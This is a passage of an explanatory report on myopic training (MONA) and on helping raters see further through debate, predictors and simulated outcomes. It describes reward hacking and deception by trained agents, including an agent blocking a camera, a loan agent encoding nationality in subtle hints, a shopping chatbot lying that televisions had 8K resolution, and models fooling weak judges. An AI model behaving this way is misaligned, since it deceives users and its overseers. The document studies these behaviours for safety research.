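The intermediate horizons belong to the extension of MONA mentioned earlier, called M-step myopia, which counts real rewards for $M$ steps and relies on approval after that. Leaving out discounting, the agent maximises

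$$\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} r^I(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) + r^A(s_{t+M-1},a_{t+M-1})$$

When $M = 1$, this is the MONA formula given earlier. When $M$ covers the whole task and there is no approval, it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

This cut-off counts rewards within the horizon in full and excludes all later ones, unlike a discount factor. That matters for safety because a large enough reward can influence training even when heavily discounted.

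A longer horizon helps by making the rater's job easier. In the bug example, a rater judging the first step has to foresee that a failing test will lead to a better repair. With $M = 2$, the assistant writes the test and then a repair, and the rater's approval of the repair counts for both steps. The rater can see the test when judging the repair, so they no longer have to predict how useful the test will be.

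The drawback is that the assistant now gains from writing a test that makes a poor repair look good. Cheating in Farquhar's coding task took exactly two steps, so a two-step horizon would have turned MONA back into ordinary training and removed all the protection. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that the effects of a horizon longer than one step are hard to predict, because rewards just beyond the horizon still shape what the agent does later, which affects how valuable its current action seems. They think this is probably less harmful than optimising for those rewards directly.

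### Approval learned from examples

The calculated approval in the grid world assumes a rater who already knows how to do the task. The pilot by Heath, mentioned earlier, replaced it with approval learned from examples. Heath started from the data that Farquhar's team had released for neural networks trained with PPO. The first two rows below come from that data, and the third is his best run with learned approval:

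| Training | Intended behaviour | Exploitation | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with exact approval | 99.9% | 0% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with learned approval | 11.9% | 0% | 1,536 |

Heath's approval came from two simple statistical models. One predicted the probability that a step would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it would lead to exploitation. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

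The agent with learned approval mostly failed at the task, but it trained for only about 1/650 as long as the others, so its low score is weak evidence about learned approval itself. Heath thinks the short training is a likely reason for the failure. It would help to train an agent with exact approval for the same 1,536 steps, because if that agent did equally badly, the learned approval would not be the cause. Heath acknowledges that the approval may also have been too weak to teach any sensible behaviour.

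The absence of exploitation isn't very reassuring either, because an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole is unlikely to block a camera and then push in two. Heath's approval also subtracted points for steps likely to lead to exploitation, which requires someone to have identified exploitation in the examples. MONA is meant to work even when nobody can identify it. The 11.9% figure was the best result from a set of runs that mostly used one random seed each, so luck may have raised it.

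### Why these tasks favour myopic training

The measured reward was wrong in all of the tasks, and Lindner acknowledged to Filan that the team had in a sense looked at situations where MONA helps performance. That choice made sense because the team wanted to find out whether myopic training prevents cheating over several steps. But it also means that they compared myopic training with an outcome reward that encouraged agents to do the wrong thing.

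If the camera could not be blocked, the reward would match what the designers wanted, and lengthening the horizon to all 50 steps would do no harm. Ordinary training would solve the task from every starting position. Myopic training with exact approval would do the same, as the theorem about perfect foresight implies, but with noisy approval it would often fail. The failures of one-step agents with noisy ratings are therefore the closest these experiments come to showing a capability cost. But those failures depend on how much noise the researchers added, and nobody has measured how that noise compares with the errors of human raters.

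The early steps were also unusually easy to get right without credit from later ones. In the loan task, the agent first summarised each application and then made its decision from the summary alone. Nothing in its myopic training rewarded it for including useful facts, and the researchers were surprised that it did so well. Lindner thinks this was because an application contained only about five to ten relevant facts and the summary could be any length, so the agent could repeat nearly all of them. He expects worse performance with long applications and short summaries. The agent would then have to learn which facts matter, and myopic training would teach it this only if the rater already knew.

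Longer-horizon training can also fail to produce strategies that agents could in theory learn. Farquhar and colleagues built another task in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent valued the item more highly in half of the auctions, so both could have gained by taking turns to win at a very low price. The researchers expected agents to learn this under ordinary training, which counted rewards across the whole series. These agents sometimes took turns and earned more, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as the myopic agents did. The researchers suspect that training was unstable because the episodes were long and both agents were learning at once, and they call the results inconclusive.

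A language model rated the tests, and the approval in the grid world came from calculated values, so none of the ratings came from people. The experiments show that myopic training can work with imperfect ratings, but we don't yet know how well it would work with a person's ratings on a long task.

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to limit capability in some cases, such as Move 37, and they don't recommend it for current systems. Lindner doesn't claim it can match outcome training when the outcome reward is well specified, but he expects it to reach a significantly superhuman level at some tasks, enough to help automate AI safety research. He also said the team had hoped to demonstrate MONA in more realistic settings but couldn't, because training language models on multi-step tasks was still very hard when they began.

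### The Go experiment that Filan proposed

To measure properly how much capability is lost, researchers need a task in which the final result is a reliable reward. Filan suggested Go, where nobody disputes who won. He proposed training a program like AlphaGo myopically, using as approval the position judgements of a program that plays about as well as a 5-dan amateur, who is strong but much weaker than a professional. Researchers would see how much better the trained program became than the amateur-level one, and then compare it with a program trained on wins and losses. The remaining gap between those two would be the capability lost.

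Lindner called this a great proposal. He expects that myopic training would not find some exceptional moves but could still advance the state of Go if the ratings were good enough. Both thought a graduate student might manage it with open-source versions of AlphaGo, though it would need a lot of computing power. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a result.

Researchers might be able to answer part of this question without any training. No move earns a reward until the game ends, so a perfectly trained myopic agent would play whichever legal move led to the position that the amateur-level program rated highest. Researchers could have that program rate the position after every legal move, then play the best one. This would show the most that a single round of myopic training could achieve with those ratings. If the resulting player was only slightly stronger than the amateur-level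 program, better training wouldn't help, and the ratings would have to improve.

The same set-up could test M-step myopia without a faulty reward complicating the result. With $M = 10$, the agent would choose moves that lead, ten moves later, to positions the amateur-level program rates highly. If Filan is right that looking this far ahead often corrects misjudged openings, it should remove most of the loss from relying on an amateur's judgement in the opening.

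## Can raters be helped to see further, and at what price?

Raters can see further if they take longer over each rating, consult people or models that predict better than they do, hear AI systems argue, or look at what happens after the system acts. Looking at results recovers the most capability, but it can also reward the system for results that only look good. The other kinds of help keep more of the protection that immediate feedback provides, but there is little evidence yet on how much they improve people's judgement of plans.

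### What Ngo and Shah disagreed about

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published a case against myopic training. Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of MONA, defended it. Their main arguments were:

1. Ngo argued that myopic training moves the burden of prediction from the machine to the human. With outcome rewards, people only have to recognise a good result. With immediate approval, they have to know in advance why an action will work, which he thought would have set AlphaGo back by years or decades. Shah replied that someone has to make the prediction, because nobody can wait 100 years to give feedback on one action. If the agent makes it, people have to trust that the agent is aiming at what they consider good. Ngo accepted that plans lasting decades need foresight either way, but he expected many consequences to show up within minutes.
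2. Ngo pointed out that any approval score can be converted into a reward with the same best policy, so trainers could give that reward to a far-sighted agent instead. Shah asked why anyone would want to. Approval has already solved credit assignment, and the conversion makes the agent solve it again. Ngo agreed about a plain conversion, but said that rewards also let people correct their earlier ratings. They can judge a speech after seeing how the audience reacts.
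3. Shah suggested that raters could watch a whole attempt and then rate each action in it. Ngo replied that this gives up the protection. If an agent's first ten actions trick the rater into thinking that the next state is wonderful, the rater will approve all ten. Shah agreed that someone worried about a ten-step deception shouldn't wait ten steps. But he said that rewards go wrong in other ways too. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles, and a person wouldn't have approved of that.
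4. Ngo argued that even a forecast can mislead the rater. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge an early paragraph, the rater has to predict the rest, and the predicted propaganda may sway them. If the forecast is too vague to include the propaganda, Ngo thought, it is also too vague to train a good novelist. Shah's broader defence was that small mistakes in approval are much less likely than small mistakes in reward to encourage something catastrophic. If an agent tried to take over the world to collect more berries, the rater would see this and disapprove.
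5. Ngo wanted agents that find strategies nobody has thought of. Shah's answer was to make the overseer stronger than the learner. A person could split a hard question into parts and have copies of the AI work on them, which is called iterated amplification, or could listen to two AIs debate. This overseer would be slow and the trained agent fast. The agent could still come up with new strategies, as long as the overseer could have found them too.

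The conversion in Ngo's second argument is simple. If $M(s,a)$ is the approval for an action, the equivalent reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

In the bug example, suppose that approval equals the true chance of success and that $\gamma = 1$. Writing the failing test gets an approval of 0.9, and so does the best step after it, so the converted reward for writing the test is $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$. The agent receives the 0.9 only at the last step, which has no later approval to subtract. The conversion has turned approval back into something like an outcome reward, and the agent again has to work out which early step led to it.

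By the end, Ngo and Shah agreed that they differed on whether people can judge an action other than by estimating how good its consequences will be. Ngo thought they can't when training a highly capable agent, so approval would be a forecast of the outcome, and it would be easier to look at the outcome itself. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. Most people reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and he doubted that they reach that judgment by predicting results. He accepted that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences, but he expected the overseer to be the more intelligent one. Ngo said the answer would depend on what happens during amplification.

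Each seems right about some tasks. A labeller can see that a line of algebra is wrong without predicting anything. But the value of a research idea depends mostly on what happens when someone tries it, and experts who judged such ideas in advance did no better than chance.

### From the rater's own plan to the real result

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. They expect approval that depends more on outcomes to bring higher measured reward and less safety.

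| Where the foresight comes from | Capability it could recover | What it could reward by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The rater imagines finishing the task themselves | Steps that would help someone as able as the rater | Steps that only look helpful to this rater |
| The rater predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Plans the rater can judge but couldn't carry out | Plans that sound better than they are |
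| A stronger predictor, such as a team of experts or a prediction market | Plans too difficult for one rater to judge | Exploits that the predictor foresees but doesn't report |
| The rater finishes the task in a simulator | Consequences that nobody foresaw | Nudging the rater into completing an exploit without noticing |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | Most of what outcome training finds, if the simulator is accurate | Any exploit that works in the simulator |
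| The rater watches the real result | Everything outcome training finds | Every exploit outcome training finds |

With any of these, the agent can also explain its action before the rater scores it. A Go program might defend an odd opening by showing how it would answer the obvious attacks. But this also rewards persuasive explanations. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes (2023) expects such explanations to become more elaborate, then turn into subtle manipulation, and even into disinformation where people can't check them. He still considers this much less bad than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape.

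Stronger predictors look promising because the ratings don't have to be quick. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that, because training can happen offline, trainers could judge a step by running prediction markets, tournaments or entire research projects. A predictor can also beat experts, as the system that Wen and colleagues trained on past experiments did. That system learned only from old results, so an agent would gain nothing from it by rigging the results of its own later experiments.

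Relying on predictors is risky because their aims may differ from the rater's. Suppose a market forecasts how an agent's loan decisions will score, and the agent has hidden the applicant's nationality in its summary. Traders who spot this can profit by predicting a high score, and they have no reason to tell anyone why they expect it. The rater then approves the summary without knowing what they are encouraging.

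### What simulated results did to two systems

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval comes from simulated results. They used the loan task described earlier, in which the agent decides from its own summary and should ignore nationality. In the artificial data, the "correct" decision matched nationality every time and cash flow only 70% of the time.

When a language model rated the summaries, myopic training kept nationality out of the decisions. The researchers then replaced those ratings with a simulation. A fixed model read each summary and made a decision, and that decision's score became the summary's approval. Training was still myopic, but the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed model's decisions followed the hints. Because that model never changed, the agent couldn't coordinate with its future self, but it could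 still learn what swayed the model.

Such hints can be very subtle. In an example from ordinary training, the agent summarised the finances of a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the teacher was Welsh, the agent mentioned her very low debt-to-income ratio. When she was English, in an otherwise identical application, it warned that she had very little disposable income. Someone reading just one of these summaries would probably see nothing wrong.

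Simulated results had the opposite effect on a shopping assistant. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot that could see the features of three products while the customer couldn't. A language model played the customer, who might need a television with 8K resolution. The customer decided whether to buy something, then judged the conversation. In one version, the customer judged it immediately. In the other, the customer first found out whether the product met the requirement.

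The chatbot trained on immediate judgements learned to lie. In one example, it told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did. The chatbot trained with hindsight admitted that none of them had it. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one or the other:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
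| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that fails the requirement has a utility of −1, and buying nothing has a utility of 0. For a suitable purchase, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scores 0.8. On this measure, people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have done better on average by buying nothing. Yet they rated it about as highly as the other chatbot until they learned the result.

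Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that the chatbot's words can change what a customer expects from a television but not what the simulator reveals about it. Exaggeration therefore stops raising the chatbot's ratings, even if the simulator is sometimes wrong. The gain in honesty also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell slightly, to 0.43, with immediate feedback. But a language model gave all the feedback during training, so the study doesn't show how much hindsight would improve a real person's ratings.

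Simulated results helped the shoppers because they measured what the customer wanted. They corrupted the loan decisions because there they measured agreement with biased records, which passed the bias on to the agent. The shopping assistant's deception was also different, because it lied within a single conversation, which myopic training doesn't prevent. Farquhar and colleagues think that, for future superhuman systems, it will be safer to keep results out of the ratings and to deal with that kind of lie by helping raters check what the system tells them.

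### Does AI assistance make raters more accurate?

Researchers have tested helping raters through debate, in which two copies of an AI system argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of factual questions about science and technology, in three turns of up to 100 words each. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong, didn't help (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

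Each question had two possible answers, so about half of the gain from debate only brought people up to the level of guessing. Pooling several people's answers, and giving confident ones more weight, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. When Carro and colleagues kept only answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the answers were left. A trainer could use only the confident ratings, but most steps would then get no feedback.

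*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result for claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser, which tended to make them more confident whether or not it was right.

Other kinds of help can make raters too trusting. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI assistant improved people's fact-checking, but that they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. For someone rating a plan, the equivalent might be a set of records from similar plans, without a predicted score. *Confirmation bias* (2025) stresses how hard it is to help people judge an AI they know is usually but not always right.

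Training usually needs far more ratings than people can give, so an AI judge often has to do the rating instead. Debate is less reliable for these judges. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but it cut the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

A weak judge can benefit more if the debaters train too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without debate, the trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With debate, the same model also trained as a critic, and was rewarded more in that role the less the judge believed the solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate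 and 77.3% when training on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers.

This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The limit fixed that, but it may also keep a critic from explaining a complicated flaw.

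These experiments all used questions that already had answers, so none of them tested people's judgement of plans. A debater could point to something that had happened, such as a plane crash in 2000, but someone arguing about a six-month research project can't point to its result. Ngo expected this problem in 2020, when he wrote that a judge of debates about actions would benefit greatly from being able to refer to later outcomes. Researchers could test whether debate helps people judge plans by repeating Wen's experiment on competing research methods, with half of the experts reading a debate before they choose.

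### Can approval teach a system to be inventive?

Byrnes doubts that a system trained this way could do much, even with good raters. He describes a version in which the AI thinks for perhaps five hours with no access to the outside world, then proposes one step, such as sending an email. People check a small share of the proposals before anyone acts on them, and each rating adjusts only the thinking since the previous proposal.

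This does reward some kinds of invention. If the AI finds a new way of brainstorming that leads to better proposals, training reinforces it, even if no human could follow the brainstorming. But the proposal has to look good to the person who checks it. Byrnes thinks the loss of capability could be "potentially infinite", meaning such an AI might be unable to do anything significant.

His conclusion assumes an AI that learns by reinforcement learning in roughly the way a human brain learns during its lifetime, and he says that his view may not apply to language models. This exception matters because a language model can already produce many sensible steps before anyone rates its output.

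But the objection is still partly right. Suppose a language model is designing a cheaper laser sensor for cars and proposes an odd experiment. A good rater may approve the experiment if the model can explain its purpose, but not if the model is following a hunch, and people make some discoveries by following hunches.

### How much of the result should a rater see?

Raters can see some of an action's consequences without seeing them all. Shah has since suggested that someone who rates an agent using a computer should see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that a click opens. He thinks this is safe and would prevent many silly mistakes. An agent could often recover from the rest. If a rater carelessly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, they can approve going back at the next step.

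Semi-myopia goes further by having the rater wait longer before scoring. The rater then has less to predict, as with a longer training horizon, but waiting is safe only if the agent can't set up something misleading in the meantime. A rater who wants to know whether a teaching method works might have to wait a year, which gives the agent many steps in which to mislead them.

Farquhar and colleagues left it to future work to find out which source of approval gives the best balance in realistic tasks. If foresight comes from reasoning, by a rater, a team of experts or a pair of debating AIs, the agent gains nothing from rigging later results, but it can't learn a strategy whose value nobody can work out in advance. It can learn such a strategy from real results, but it can just as easily learn an exploit that nobody recognises.
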